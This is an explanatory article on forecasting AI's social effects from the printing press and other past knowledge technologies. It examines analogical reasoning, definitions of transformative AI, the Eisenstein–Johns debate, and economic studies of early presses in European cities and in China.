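# Forecasting the social effects of AI from the printing press and other past changes in knowledge technology

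## What does it mean to forecast from an earlier change in knowledge technology?

Forecasting from an earlier change in knowledge technology means using what followed a past invention as evidence of what will follow a new one. The past invention is most often the printing press, and the new one is currently artificial intelligence (AI). Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026) list printing, electricity and steam power among the precedents that scholars, technologists and policymakers routinely turn to in *AI is (not) the new*.

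A knowledge technology is a technique for recording, copying, finding or producing knowledge, such as writing, printing, the internet or the large language model. A large language model is an AI system that learns from a very large body of human writing to predict and generate language. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) explains that the system breaks this writing into words and estimates how probable long sequences of them are, which lets it predict the words that come next. Tens of thousands of people then rate its outputs, and developers use the ratings to adjust the model. A chatbot is such a model with a conversational interface.

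Social organisation is the lasting way a society divides work, authority and membership, including who farms, who governs, who may teach or preach, and who belongs. The French sociologist Émile Durkheim described one change in it, from societies of similar people to societies of specialists. Transformative change is rarer. It alters how a whole society lives and organises itself, on the scale of the agricultural revolution, when hunter-gatherers became settled farmers, or the industrial revolution, when production moved into mechanised factories.

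The dates below, apart from the last, come from a longer list by Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*.

| Date | Change | What became possible |
|---|---|---|
| c. 3200 BCE | Writing | Records outside human memory, and with them administration and contracts |
| 1450s | Printing in Europe | Copies of a text at a small fraction of the old cost |
| 18th–19th century | Industrialisation | Growth beyond pre-modern limits, through fossil fuels and machines |
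| 1990s–2000s | The internet | Communication at almost no cost |
| From 2022 | Chatbots for the general public | Answers that a program composes on request |

Printers worked in China and Korea for centuries before Johannes Gutenberg, in Europe, combined a press, metal type, oil-based ink and a casting mould into one system. Steam engines and factories are not knowledge technologies, but the table includes industrialisation because forecasters use it as a benchmark for very large change.

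### The forecast as an argument

The book historian Drimmer (2025), in *The Printing Press Democratized Knowledge*, paraphrases the popular version of the forecast in order to reject it: as Gutenberg freed the minds of medieval Europeans and launched them into modernity, so AI will raise humanity to a higher plane. A more careful forecaster would drop the uplift and fill in the missing steps. The reasoning then has four premises and a conclusion:

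1. A past technology changed how people handled knowledge.
2. The social organisation of the societies that adopted it later changed.
3. The technology helped to cause that change through a mechanism, that is, a chain of causes leading from the one to the other.
4. AI resembles the technology in the respects that the mechanism needs.
5. Therefore people should expect a comparable reorganisation from AI.

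Popular statements of the forecast tend to support the first premise well and the third and fourth poorly. *Crossed Wires* (2026), a technology column in Daily Maverick, reports that by 1500 between 250 and 280 European towns had presses, which had printed about 20 million books. The continent then had about 70 million inhabitants. Those numbers are good evidence that the handling of knowledge changed. The column then says that the press "catalysed" the Reformation, the Scientific Revolution, the newspaper and the nation-state, but doesn't support that causal claim further. It also lists nineteen modern "Gutenberg presses", among them blockchain, gene editing and space technology. None of these three copies texts, so their likeness to printing can only be that each is new and important.

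Qadri and colleagues, who work at Google, object to such loose comparisons. Someone who calls AI a new printing press may mean how far texts spread, how established authorities lost control of knowledge, or how quickly culture changed. Each reading implies a different lesson and a different policy, and a government that picks the wrong reading will regulate the wrong property of AI.

### When a likeness counts

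Suppose a gardener grew good tomatoes on her balcony last summer and expects peppers to do well there this year. The tomatoes are the source case, the known past case she reasons from, and the peppers are the target case, the uncertain one she reasons about. The two plants are alike in many ways: they came from the same shop, stand in blue pots, bear red fruit, and thrive in warmth and strong light. Only the last likeness supports her forecast, because warmth and light made the tomatoes grow well. If a neighbour has since built a wall that shades the balcony, her forecast fails no matter how many likenesses she can list. If she never knew why the tomatoes did well, she can't tell which likenesses to rely on.

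Philosophers have tried to state the rule behind this. In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse distinguished horizontal relations, the likenesses and differences between two cases, from vertical relations within one case, such as that between light and a good crop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives her three conditions for an acceptable argument from analogy. First, the two cases must share observable properties. Second, the vertical relations in the source must be causal, with no compelling reason to deny that causes of the same kind operate in the target. Third, it must not have been shown that the target lacks something essential to the source. Physicists once understood heat by analogy with a flowing fluid. On Hesse's account, that analogy became unacceptable once they discovered that the quantity of heat does not stay constant,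 because a constant quantity of fluid was central to the theory of flow.

Counting similarities cannot replace the causal condition. The philosopher Peter Achinstein noticed that "has the same colour as", applied to swans, has the same logical form as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Swans of the same colour commonly gather in groups, but it would be absurd to conclude that congruent line segments do too.

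Hesse's conditions are too strict in places. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory. He knew that pointed objects attract the fluid and proposed that they would attract lightning too. The inference was reasonable even though he had only a strong correlation and knew of no cause linking the twelve properties to the thirteenth. But Franklin could call for a test, and he ended with the words "Let the experiment be made." Forecasters of social change can't rerun the fifteenth century without the press or try AI on a separate society first, so they depend on causal knowledge far more than Franklin did.

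Paul Bartha's 2010 theory keeps the core of Hesse's idea and relaxes the rest. It has two requirements. The first, prior association, is that the reasoner spells out a clear connection in the source case between the known similarities and the further feature projected onto the target. The connection may be causal, statistical or mathematical. The second, potential for generalisation, is that there is some reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, and no critical disanalogy, which is a difference that breaks the connection. The gardener meets the first requirement because she knows why the tomatoes cropped, but the shading wall means she fails the second.

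For AI, this means that the forecast depends mainly on the third and fourth premises. Historians first have to explain how printing altered social organisation, because only then can anyone say which features of printing AI would have to share. If the mechanism was the making of many identical copies, which the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein called typographical fixity, then a chatbot that words its answer afresh each time is a poor match. If the mechanism was easier access to what other people had found out, a chatbot is a much closer match.

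Writers who agree that AI has precedents disagree about which ones. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) groups the printing press with the steam engine and electricity as general-purpose technologies, which people can build into almost every sector of the economy. It adds that AI, unlike most of its predecessors, substitutes for thinking and not mainly for muscle. Farrell and colleagues instead group large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use and reorganise information that others produced. They hold that the effects of such technologies differ markedly from those of steam or electricity. Both groupings are accurate, so choosing between them requires a view about which property produces the social effects.

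Even a good analogy may not tell a forecaster how likely an outcome is. Bartha and others distinguish two ways an analogy can make a conclusion plausible. It can raise the conclusion's probability, or it can show that the idea deserves investigation. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued that since the other planets orbit the sun and turn on their axes as the Earth does, it was "not unreasonable to think" that they too might hold life. The philosopher Susan Stebbing found this argument suggestive because its conclusion was so modest. John Stuart Mill gave it no weight, since people knew almost nothing about the planetary conditions that bear on life. A comparison between AI and print can likewise suggest an effect worth investigating without making that effect more probable, and someone who turns it into a percentage needs evidence from elsewhere.

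Other analogies are meant to persuade rather than predict. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (2026) recounts Hesse's example, in which people compare a state and its citizens to a father and his children in order to draw moral conclusions. People who talk of a new Gutenberg moment are sometimes doing the same thing, urging an audience to admire a technology or not to obstruct it.

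### That, how large, which way and how soon

Someone who says that AI will do what printing did may mean only that AI will change how society is organised, or may also be predicting the size, direction or timing of that change. Evidence for one of these claims may give no support to the others.

Predicting that change will come, without saying what kind, requires the least historical evidence. Farrell and colleagues argue that large models will probably have profound effects because many earlier cultural technologies did. They also cite Wikipedia as a new cultural technology whose effects may be limited. To estimate how likely profound effects are, a forecaster would have to include such cases in a reference class, the set of past cases used to calculate the chance of a new outcome.

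Claims about size often take the form of a ratio. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) uses public data to compare the yearly growth of world income per person before and after past industrial revolutions. Growth rose from 0.54% to 1.20% with the second, which the paper dates from about 1870 to 1914, and from 1.20% to 2.50% with the third, the digital one after 1970. The paper then models a future in which AI has an economic impact of similar scale. This calculation assumes the third premise. The ratios cannot show how much of each acceleration the new technology caused, since trade, medicine, schooling and the number of countries with modern industry also changed over the same decades.

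Past changes in knowledge technology are a better guide to the size of AI's social effects than to their direction. When markets and bureaucracies spread in the nineteenth century, Mill expected commerce to acquaint people with other ways of life and soften their quarrels; Max Weber, a generation or two later, feared a deadening sameness. Farrell and colleagues recall this disagreement because it is also unclear whether language models will make culture more uniform or more fragmented. Direction is hard to predict partly because some of a technology's effects follow from how it works, while others depend on institutions and choices. Qadri and colleagues call the first kind structural and the second contingent. The ability to produce thousands of identical texts was a structural consequence of the press, but in their account the break-up of the Western Church was contingent on translations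 into everyday languages and on princes who protected the reformers.

Makrehchi makes a different kind of directional claim. He lists seven past upheavals, including the Black Death and the arrival of nuclear weapons, and argues that new institutions eventually absorbed each one. He therefore expects societies to bring AI's ordinary effects under control, though perhaps not its worst risks. A plague and a printing press share no mechanism, so the list fails Bartha's test of prior association. It shows that societies have often recovered from shocks, but it doesn't explain why they would recover from AI's effects.

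Forecasters often abandon their precedent when they turn to timing. The Daily Maverick columnist expects change on the scale that followed the press, but at a faster pace. He argues that the press had decades to spread and institutions had time to respond, but "There is no such luxury now." He may be right. But if slow spread partly shaped Europe's reorganisation, then a fast technology lacks one of the conditions behind that outcome, and the precedent becomes weaker evidence for a comparable outcome as well as a comparable schedule. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, leave the timeframe open. They think that AI could match the effects of electricity much sooner than electricity produced them, because it can run on existing information systems.

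### "Transformative AI" as a historical comparison

AI forecasters also use past changes to define one of their main terms, transformative AI. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Karnofsky (2016) defined it as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves much to judgement, he added a more detailed definition, which a system can meet in any of three ways, none of which requires a humanlike mind. It could perform, without human help, every function of the scientists who develop a technology that goes on to drive such a transition. It could do the work behind most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or behind more than half of all wages, at about the cost of human workers. Or it could itself be the main driver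 of the transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

Muehlhauser writes in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that readers kept underestimating how large a change the term refers to. He blames the popular phrase "4th industrial revolution", which usually refers to something much smaller. To show the difference, he charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. The change after the first industrial revolution is larger than any other on the chart, including those associated with the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars and the later industrial revolutions. If the printing press's largest achievement was to help bring about the Scientific Revolution, then AI with effects as large as printing's would fall well short of "transformative" on these measures. It would qualify only if printing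 also helped cause industrialisation, which involves a longer causal chain and is harder to establish.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found Karnofsky's definition, and three others then in use, too vague to settle what counts as transformative AI, and proposed three levels of it. All three involve practically irreversible change, meaning that no motivated group could undo it with the knowledge and resources it has. Narrowly transformative AI could bring such change to one domain, as nuclear weapons did to warfare. Transformative AI could bring it to most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. Radically transformative AI could also alter the basic measures of human progress and well-being, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. Karnofsky's "transformative" corresponds to their "radically transformative", so anyone comparing forecasts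 has to check which definitions each forecaster used.

The precedents for their top level are whole periods rather than individual inventions. They see no consensus that any single technology has ever produced change on that scale, and point instead to clusters of technologies interacting with other social factors. Elsewhere in the paper, though, they suggest that one critical technology set off each revolution, plant domestication for the agricultural and steam power for the industrial. They also argue that AI may be less a single technology than a method that yields a cluster of them. Either way, forecasters have little precedent for predicting change on the scale of the industrial revolution from a single device.

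Some economists now define transformative AI by capability. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) applies the term to AI that would let unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than people, then quotes Karnofsky's definition as though it were equivalent. The two differ because Karnofsky's definition includes systems with far narrower abilities if their effects are large enough, whereas full automation describes what machines can do and doesn't by itself establish the social effects.

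A definition by comparison specifies how large an event would be but gives no reason to expect it. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more, based mainly on long discussions with technical advisers about the remaining obstacles in AI research and, to a lesser extent, on surveys of experts. He used history only to argue that a third such transition should not be dismissed as unprecedented or impossible, since two have occurred in roughly 10,000 years, one of them within the last 300.

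## What did the printing press change in Europe?

Gutenberg began printing in Mainz around 1450. *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar 2011) reports that by 1500 the price of books in Europe had fallen by two-thirds and printers had opened presses in 205 cities. Few dispute figures like these, but scholars disagree about what effects cheaper books had and how much of those effects the press itself explains. Historians have studied what happened to particular texts to learn how printing had its effects, while economists have compared cities with and without presses.

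### Eisenstein's three mechanisms

The best-known argument that the printing press changed Europe is Elizabeth Eisenstein's *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979). *The Unacknowledged Revolution* (Duffy, 2000) describes the book as mainly a work of synthesis on the first century of printing. Eisenstein had published the core of the argument eleven years earlier in *Some Conjectures about the Impact of Printing on Western Society and Thought* (1968), where she called her speculations "possibly unfounded and certainly still shaky" and hoped they would provoke further research. She thought her colleagues had neglected the subject, and in *The Printing Revolution in Early Modern Europe* she complains that many studies of the last five centuries never mention printing.

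Elizabeth Eisenstein began with the spread of printing workshops across Europe and deliberately skipped what happened in Gutenberg's own. She traced three main effects of that spread on knowledge: dissemination, standardisation and typographical fixity.

Dissemination is the increase in the supply of books. A hard-working copyist produced two books in a little under a year. A printed edition usually ran to between two hundred and a thousand copies, and one copyist would have needed more than two centuries to produce five hundred. Printing spread one text among many readers and also brought many texts to one reader. Eisenstein thought the usual remark about print spreading ideas left out this second half of the effect. Scholars who had once travelled from library to library could now compare texts at home.

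Printing helped people improve maps by making them easier to compare. Printers reproduced maps in the tradition of Ptolemy, a second-century geographer, along with twelfth-century world maps. Sailors had long used more accurate charts, but they drew them by hand and few other people had seen them. In Eisenstein's account, the circulation of so many conflicting maps encouraged people to resolve the differences. Geographers first reproduced ancient work and then, quite quickly, surpassed it. Abraham Ortelius published his atlas in Antwerp in 1570.

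More books did not always mean better knowledge. In 1463 Marsilio Ficino translated a collection of mystical writings that his contemporaries took for the wisdom of ancient Egypt. Printers issued fifteen editions before 1500 and many more over the next century. Isaac Casaubon did not prove until the early seventeenth century that the collection dated from the third century AD.

Standardisation means that readers in different places had the same text, or nearly the same. A scribe could correct a mistake in the copy on his desk, but other copies had different mistakes. A printer could publish a list of errata that told scattered readers where to find an error and how to correct it. Eisenstein points out that Erasmus could do this in the sixteenth century, but Jerome, who translated the Bible into Latin more than a thousand years earlier, could not. Printing also multiplied mistakes on a scale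 no scribe could match. In the "wicked Bible" of 1631, the printers left "not" out of the commandment against adultery, and were fined for it. Eisenstein cared less about individual words than about the new supply of identical maps, diagrams, tables and dictionaries, which gave people in different towns a common reference.

She thought typographical fixity, the power of print to preserve a text in many identical copies, was possibly the most important of all. Scribes introduced errors whenever they copied a manuscript, and if they stopped copying it, it was eventually lost to damp, fire, theft or vermin. *De rerum natura*, a long poem by the Roman philosopher Lucretius, was nearly lost this way. Poggio Bracciolini found a manuscript of it in 1417, which has since disappeared. Someone had made a copy, but the poem's future was uncertain until a printer published it in 1473. Thirty more editions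 followed before 1600, so no single accident could then remove the poem from European libraries.

The fixity of printed texts also affected law and language. English officials proclaimed Magna Carta twice a year in every shire, yet by 1237 people were already confused about which charter was meant. By 1533 English readers could see from a chronological table in a printed collection of statutes how often later kings had confirmed Magna Carta. Eisenstein suggested that struggles over precedent probably grew fiercer because a printed precedent was harder to forget. She also drew on the printing historian S. H. Steinberg, who had compared small language groups in the sixteenth century. A language in which printers issued a few primers, catechisms or Bibles could survive as a literary language and later support a national culture, while one without them tended to decline into a spoken dialect.

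The language comparison is her strongest evidence because it includes groups without print. Lucretius and the atlas are cases in which print plainly helped. Studying only cases where the effect occurred, known as selection on the outcome, makes a supposed cause look stronger than it is. Such cases can show that a mechanism was possible, but not how often it operated.

### Johns's objection

In *The Nature of the Book* (1998), Adrian Johns attacked Eisenstein's argument and denied that the press itself made texts reliable. He argued that people had to make them reliable, through the reputations of printers and booksellers, the discipline of guilds, and laws that set who could print a work and who counted as a pirate. The literary scholar Peter Stallybrass summarises Johns's case as holding that printed books were no more fixed, reliable or standardised than manuscripts, that printers often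 sold them in small runs to narrow groups, and that readers varied in how they used them and whether they read them at all. According to Stallybrass, most scholars in the field believe that Johns finally discredited Eisenstein's thesis. Stallybrass himself disagrees and argues that the case for print's revolutionary effects is even stronger than she made it.

Some of the technical evidence favours Johns. Dittmar cites two researchers who analysed the letters in a papal bull that Gutenberg printed in 1456. They found hundreds of different versions of each letter, which suggests that he had not yet worked out how to cast identical type in quantity. But Eisenstein had already accepted that early editions varied from copy to copy and that printers issued countless errata. She was comparing print with manuscripts, whose users could not identify and report variations as readers of printed books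 could.

The harder disagreement is over whether the fixity of printed texts led to regulation or depended on it. In 1469 a Venetian printer obtained an exclusive right to print and sell a book for a set period, and by 1474 Venice was protecting inventors too. Eisenstein regarded such laws as by-products of fixity, because once a text or technique could be set down permanently under someone's name, officials had to decide who owned it. Johns thought fixity depended on regulation, because readers could trust a printed text only if someone enforced the rules of the trade.

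Both can be right if preserving a text is separate from making its copies reliable. Preservation requires little more than many copies in different places, which the press supplied almost by itself. Lucretius's work became safe from loss in the 1470s, when, as Dittmar notes, printing was still outside guild regulations and anyone with the money and skill could enter the trade. But knowing that a particular copy matched what the author wrote required editors, honest printers and some penalty for cheating, and Johns's objection is strongest on this point.

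Eisenstein and Johns debated the question in the *American Historical Review* in February 2002, in a forum that Anthony Grafton introduced under the title "How Revolutionary Was the Print Revolution?" Eisenstein (2002) defended her position in *An Unacknowledged Revolution Revisited*, Johns (2002) answered in *How to Acknowledge a Revolution*, and Eisenstein wrote a short reply. In the second edition of her shorter book, she discusses the controversies and reaffirms her view that printing brought about a communications revolution.

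Eisenstein thought reliable knowledge followed largely from the press itself, while Johns thought it depended on the institutions that made books trustworthy. If Johns is right, a forecaster who reasons from print has to ask whether similar institutions exist for the new technology.

### Did cities with presses grow faster?

Economists had looked for an effect of printing on productivity and income per person across whole economies and found none. One of them, Gregory Clark, called the effect "unmeasurably small" because book production was a minor part of the economy. Dittmar suspected that the benefits lay outside the book trade and appeared locally, so he compared cities.

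Dittmar had reasons to expect a printing press to benefit its own town. Books were heavy, fragile and sensitive to damp. Insuring and transporting 21 of them from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain cost as much as a skilled craftsman earned in thirty days. Printers therefore often reprinted a work locally instead of shipping it, and pamphlets and other small items travelled even less than books. A town with a press also had easier access to bookkeeping manuals and to textbooks of commercial arithmetic, the first of which appeared at Treviso in 1478. Printing workshops brought scholars, merchants and metalworkers together. Dittmar had no figures for income by city, so he used population instead. Deaths exceeded births in towns of this period, so a city could grow only by attracting migrants, which usually meant it was prospering.

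His basic comparison controls for other likely influences on growth, including ports, rivers, universities, capitals, local institutions and initial size. Between 1400 and 1500, cities that had a press by 1500 grew no faster than others, within the margin of error. Between 1500 and 1600 they grew faster by 0.19 on a logarithmic scale, which left them about a fifth larger than similar cities without an early press. By 1800 the gap was about 35%, so most of it had opened by 1600.

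Printers did not choose towns at random, however. They wanted customers and a rich backer, so they may have picked places that were about to flourish anyway. To get round this, Dittmar used an instrumental variable, which influences who gets the technology but has no other connection with the outcome. His instrument was distance from Mainz. In the 1450s only a few men there knew how to cast metal type, which took a precise mixture of lead, tin and antimony, and no one published full instructions until 1540. The printers who carried the craft abroad were nearly all Germans, and most had trained with Gutenberg and his partners or with their former apprentices. Towns near Mainz therefore tended to get presses sooner simply because they were near.

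The calculation has two steps. Dittmar first estimates how distance affected the chance of having a press by 1500, and then how it affected growth over the next century. A city twice as far from Mainz was about 4 percentage points less likely to have a press, and it grew about 2% less. If distance slowed growth only by keeping presses away, dividing the second effect by the first gives the effect of a press:

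effect of a press on growth = (effect of distance on growth) ÷ (effect of distance on having a press)

The ratio of the published coefficients, −0.03 and −0.06, is about 0.5. The exact estimate is 0.58, which implies that an early press made a city 78% larger by 1600 than it would otherwise have been. As a check, the same exercise with distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg produced no significant effect for any of them.

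This estimate has a standard error of 0.29, so the data are compatible with almost no effect and with a tripling of population. The method also requires that nothing about being near Mainz, apart from printing, helped a city to grow. Dittmar tests this by checking whether nearby cities were already growing faster between 1400 and 1500, and reports no significant relationship. But the coefficient for that earlier century is −0.05, larger in magnitude than the −0.03 he finds after printing, and it fails to reach significance only because the estimate is so imprecise. In an earlier version that compared cities within the same country, the relationship ran in the opposite direction, again without significance. The test therefore doesn't rule out that cities near Mainz had some older advantage.

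The advantage was also very uneven. Dittmar separates sea ports from inland cities in a sample of 202 cities with population figures for every century from 1300. Ports with early presses grew far faster than other ports between 1500 and 1600, though the sample contains only 16 such ports. Among the 157 inland cities, a press made no detectable difference. Printed manuals on exchange rates and bookkeeping were most useful to people who had goods to ship. In the Netherlands, cities with early presses grew more slowly than the others in the sixteenth century. Dittmar suggests that religious war, which printers had helped to inflame, may have cancelled the economic gains. A press seems to have helped a city grow when it also had trade and peace, conditions that a forecast based only on the press would leave out.

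### Presses and the spread of Protestantism

The claim that printing helped cause the Reformation, the sixteenth-century movement that split the Western Church, is old and has distinguished opponents. Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin, who wrote a classic history of the early printed book, called it "ridiculous" to regard the Reformation as a product of the press. Opponents suspect that educated, self-governing cities would have welcomed both printers and reformers, without either causing the other.

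To separate the two, *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2012) uses data on cities in Central and Western Europe and the same instrument, distance from Mainz. It estimates how much an early press raised the chance that a city was Protestant at each of three dates.

| Year | Extra chance of being Protestant for a city with a press by 1500 |
|---|---|
| 1530 | 52.1 percentage points |
| 1560 | 43.6 percentage points |
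| 1600 | 28.7 percentage points |

In the published version, Rubin (2014) estimates that the effect for 1600 was at least 29 points. He suggests that the effect declined because politics increasingly decided which cities stayed Protestant, and because printing reached more of the towns that had lacked it in 1500. As those comparison towns acquired presses, the measured difference would have shrunk even if printing had lost none of its influence.

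Rubin's proposed mechanism is the speed of printing. Martin Luther at first circulated his theses of 1517 privately, but printed editions soon appeared in Leipzig, Magdeburg, Nuremberg and Basel. By 1520 he had written thirty works that had sold more than 300,000 copies. Rubin cites Johns's finding that scribal culture lasted well over a century after the press arrived, but he can answer it because his argument depends on printers reproducing pamphlets faster than scribes could. It doesn't require every copy to be accurate. Johns's critique therefore weakens the case for fixity much more than the case for dissemination.

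Print alone did not convert cities to the Reformation. Rubin describes how small groups of educated priests and scholars took up Luther's message and preached it from positions inside the Church, and how city councils then appointed sympathetic clergy. Fifty of the 65 imperial cities of the Holy Roman Empire, a patchwork of German and neighbouring states, accepted the Reformation at least for a time. Cologne did not, although it was one of the Empire's first centres of printing.

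Rubin's result, like Dittmar's, depends on the assumption that distance from Mainz affected the outcome only through printing. But Mainz lay in the Holy Roman Empire, and many of the cities where reformers found it easiest to work were self-governing cities in the Empire, so places near Mainz may have turned Protestant for other reasons. Rubin controls for many influences on the supply of Protestant ideas and the demand for them, but no test can prove that he has included them all. His result also raises the possibility that some of the growth Dittmar credits to printing came through religion, if presses spread Protestantism and Protestant insistence on reading the Bible raised literacy and prosperity. Dittmar's estimate barely changes when he controls for distance from Luther's Wittenberg, which suggests that most of the growth did not come through religion.

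### Competition between printers

Dittmar's later research with Skipper Seabold compares cities that already had presses. The historian Andrew Pettegree had argued that controlled markets inhibited new religious ideas. To test this, the two economists used the inscriptions in which printers identified themselves to count the firms in each city. Naked Capitalism's *Media, Markets and Institutional Change* (2015) summarizes the results. The study covers more than 190 cities, of which 55 had printing before 1517. Those with more firms just before the Reformation went on to produce more Protestant works, even after accounting for the amount and kind of their earlier printing.

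This comparison has the same problem as the others, because a lively city might have attracted both rival printers and religious dissent. *New media, competition and growth* addresses this by studying what happened after the owner of a printing firm died prematurely, which changed competition in his city for reasons unrelated to its religion or economy. The paper uses yearly records of more than 7,000 firms in over 300 cities between 1454 and 1600. It finds that the dead owner's firm printed far less, but newcomers entered the market, and the city ended up with a lasting increase in competition and printing.

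Dittmar and Seabold, in *New media and competition*, conclude that competition predicts what printers chose to publish. Cities that printed more books for business education grew faster, and cities that printed more Protestant books were more likely to change their institutions. They confirm these relationships using the printers' deaths. Their findings bring the economic evidence partly into line with Johns, because two cities with the same machine could have different histories depending on how the trade was organised. But Johns was interested in how guilds and laws made books credible, whereas Dittmar and Seabold show what happened when rivals could enter freely.

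### From differences between cities to the effect on Europe

All these studies can show that cities with a press in 1500 were larger or more often Protestant a century later than similar cities without one and, if the instrument is valid, that the press was the reason. Popular accounts draw much broader conclusions from them. Axios' *Gutenberg's legacy and populism* (2019), reporting on Dittmar and Seabold, suggests that competition among printers may have been as responsible as the press itself for setting off the Reformation, the Scientific Revolution and the Industrial Age. Dittmar and Seabold did not measure effects on the Scientific Revolution or the Industrial Age.

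A comparison between cities misses any benefit they all shared. Once a printer had published Lucretius, the poem was safe for readers everywhere, including those in towns with no press. Standard maps and tables were useful wherever merchants carried them. Fixity and standardisation are the parts of Eisenstein's argument that depend least on living near a workshop, so they would barely affect Dittmar's figures even if they transformed Europe. The studies give some support to Eisenstein's claims about dissemination, especially of locally printed works, but hardly test the rest of her argument.

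Comparing cities can also exaggerate the effect of printing, because cities grew by attracting migrants, some of whom may have come from other cities. Dittmar calculates that printing accounted for between 18% and 68% of European city growth in the sixteenth century, assuming that presses did not slow growth in cities without them. He offers evidence for that assumption, but if it is wrong, part of the measured effect is people moving between cities, which adds nothing to city growth across Europe as a whole.

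The closest test of printing's effect on a whole civilisation is a comparison with societies that had printing or writing under other conditions, such as China and Korea, but those societies also differed from Europe in many other ways. Population and religious affiliation also measure only part of social organisation. Rubin's outcome comes close, because the Reformation changed who held authority and who belonged to which church. City growth is a sign of prosperity but a much weaker measure of how people divided work or power.

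### How long the effects took

Most of Eisenstein's landmarks came about a century or more after Gutenberg, but the effects that economists and historians of religion describe came sooner. The dates below come from Eisenstein, Dittmar and Rubin.

| Development | Year | Years after 1450 |
|---|---|---|
| First known printed arithmetic book | 1478 | 28 |
| Books at about a third of their old price | 1500 | 50 |
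| Luther's theses | 1517 | 67 |
| Conrad Gesner's bibliography of 12,000 works | 1545 | 95 |
| Erasmus Reinhold's astronomical tables | 1551 | 101 |
| Ortelius's atlas | 1570 | 120 |
| Joseph Scaliger's revised chronology of history | 1583 | 133 |

The delay in science led Febvre and Martin to doubt that printing had hastened new theories. Nicolaus Copernicus published his book placing the sun at the centre of the planets in 1543, but no second edition appeared until 1566. For most of printing's first century, printers reproduced old texts faster than new ones. Eisenstein replied that a new theory could come from comparing old books. Astronomers had no revolutionary new observations until half a century after Copernicus died, but during his lifetime (1473 to 1543) printers were bringing the old data within every scholar's reach. His ideas also spread beyond the buyers of his book, because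 Reinhold used it to calculate the *Prutenic Tables* of 1551, which astronomers consulted widely. Her reply shows that counting editions understates Copernicus's influence. She does not demonstrate that he needed printed books to reach his theory, and leaves that question for further study.

If her account is right, the lag was part of how print had its effects, because scholars had to gather the inherited texts, notice that they conflicted, correct them, and publish corrections that the next generation could build on. The volume of print also grew slowly at first. Fourie, in *What is an Incunabulum?*, gives almost 200 million volumes for the century after 1500, about ten times the 20 million printed in the first fifty years. Rubin, relying on Eisenstein, puts that early output at nearly eight million, which would make the later acceleration even steeper.

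Early evidence could also be misleading. In 1500 most printed books were religious, and most were in Latin. The Catholic Church was one of the printers' biggest customers. It ordered liturgical books, papal decrees, propaganda for its crusade against the Turks, and indulgences. These were certificates of remission from punishment for sin, and Luther would attack their sale in 1517. Anyone who judged the press by its first fifty years had good reason to expect it would strengthen the Church.

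## Why did printing and writing have different effects in different places?

The studies of European towns compared places that shared an alphabet, a Church and a learned language, and that lay in a region divided among many rival rulers. They cannot show how much the effects of the press depended on these conditions. Elsewhere, people printed books under very different conditions, and some learned to write without going to school. Their experience is a better test of whether the technology alone explains the effects.

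To find out how often printing leads to upheaval, a researcher has to look at the societies that had it, including those where little changed. Forecasters seldom do this. Europe is the best-remembered case because upheaval followed the press there, so relying on it alone is selection on the outcome, the same weakness as in Eisenstein's examples of Lucretius and the atlas. Similarly, a survey of lottery winners would not show what usually happens to people who buy tickets. Hippe (2015), *Why did the knowledge transition occur in the West*, takes a similar approach to the one described here, comparing Europe with Korea and the Ottoman Empire. He notes that Western economists have written a good deal about China but very little about Korea.

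### Chinese woodblocks

Printing most likely began in China in the seventh century, and *Printing Technologies and Book Production in Seventeenth Century Japan* dates its history in Korea and Japan from the eighth. A carver cut a whole page in relief on a wooden block, and a printer inked the block and rubbed paper against it. The oldest printed book with an exact date is a Chinese copy of the Diamond Sutra, a Buddhist scripture, from 868. China also had movable type first. In 1088 the scholar Shen Kuo described how the artisan Bi Sheng had made separate characters out of clay. But Chinese printers mostly kept using blocks, and produced far fewer books than European printers did after Gutenberg.

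One common explanation is the difference in scripts. With an alphabet, a printer can set any text from a few dozen letters and signs. A Chinese printer needed thousands of different characters, with many copies of the common ones, to set type for a whole book. If this made printing expensive, books would have stayed scarce.

*The great divergence and the economics of printing* (Angeles, 2016) models a commercial printer's choice between woodblocks and movable type. Blocks suit a script with many characters because the printer needs no stock of type. He can also store the blocks and print more copies when customers ask for them. With movable type he has to break up each page to reuse the characters, so he must guess in advance how many copies he will sell. Angeles finds that blocks were a rational choice for Chinese printers and did not make printing more expensive. The script can therefore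 explain why China kept to woodblocks, but not why it had fewer books. His simulations also predict that movable type would have been profitable in some special circumstances, which closely match the historical record of its use. This match gives the model some support, though its results still depend on its assumptions. Printers in seventeenth-century Japan, who knew both techniques, also went back to blocks after a period of using type.

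A state monopoly can't explain the gap either, because China's publishers between the ninth and thirteenth centuries included Buddhist institutions, individual scholars and commercial houses as well as the imperial state, according to *Medieval and Early Modern East Asia*. Ting Xu's study of Chinese and European books, in Medieval.eu's *Medieval Manuscripts and Printed Books from China and Europe ca. 581–1840*, attributes the slower growth of skills and knowledge in China to centralised censorship. But European governments and the Church censored books too, so the difference may have been that a European printer could often move to a neighbouring jurisdiction and keep working.

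Economic growth did not closely follow printing in China or north-western Europe. Broadberry and Zhai (2025), in *Innovation and the Great Divergence*, estimate that Chinese productivity grew under the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127) and mostly fell under the Ming and Qing (1368–1912). China had printers throughout, so printing alone explains neither the rise nor the fall. Broadberry and Zhai also trace the growth of income per person in north-western Europe back to the fourteenth century, before Gutenberg's press.

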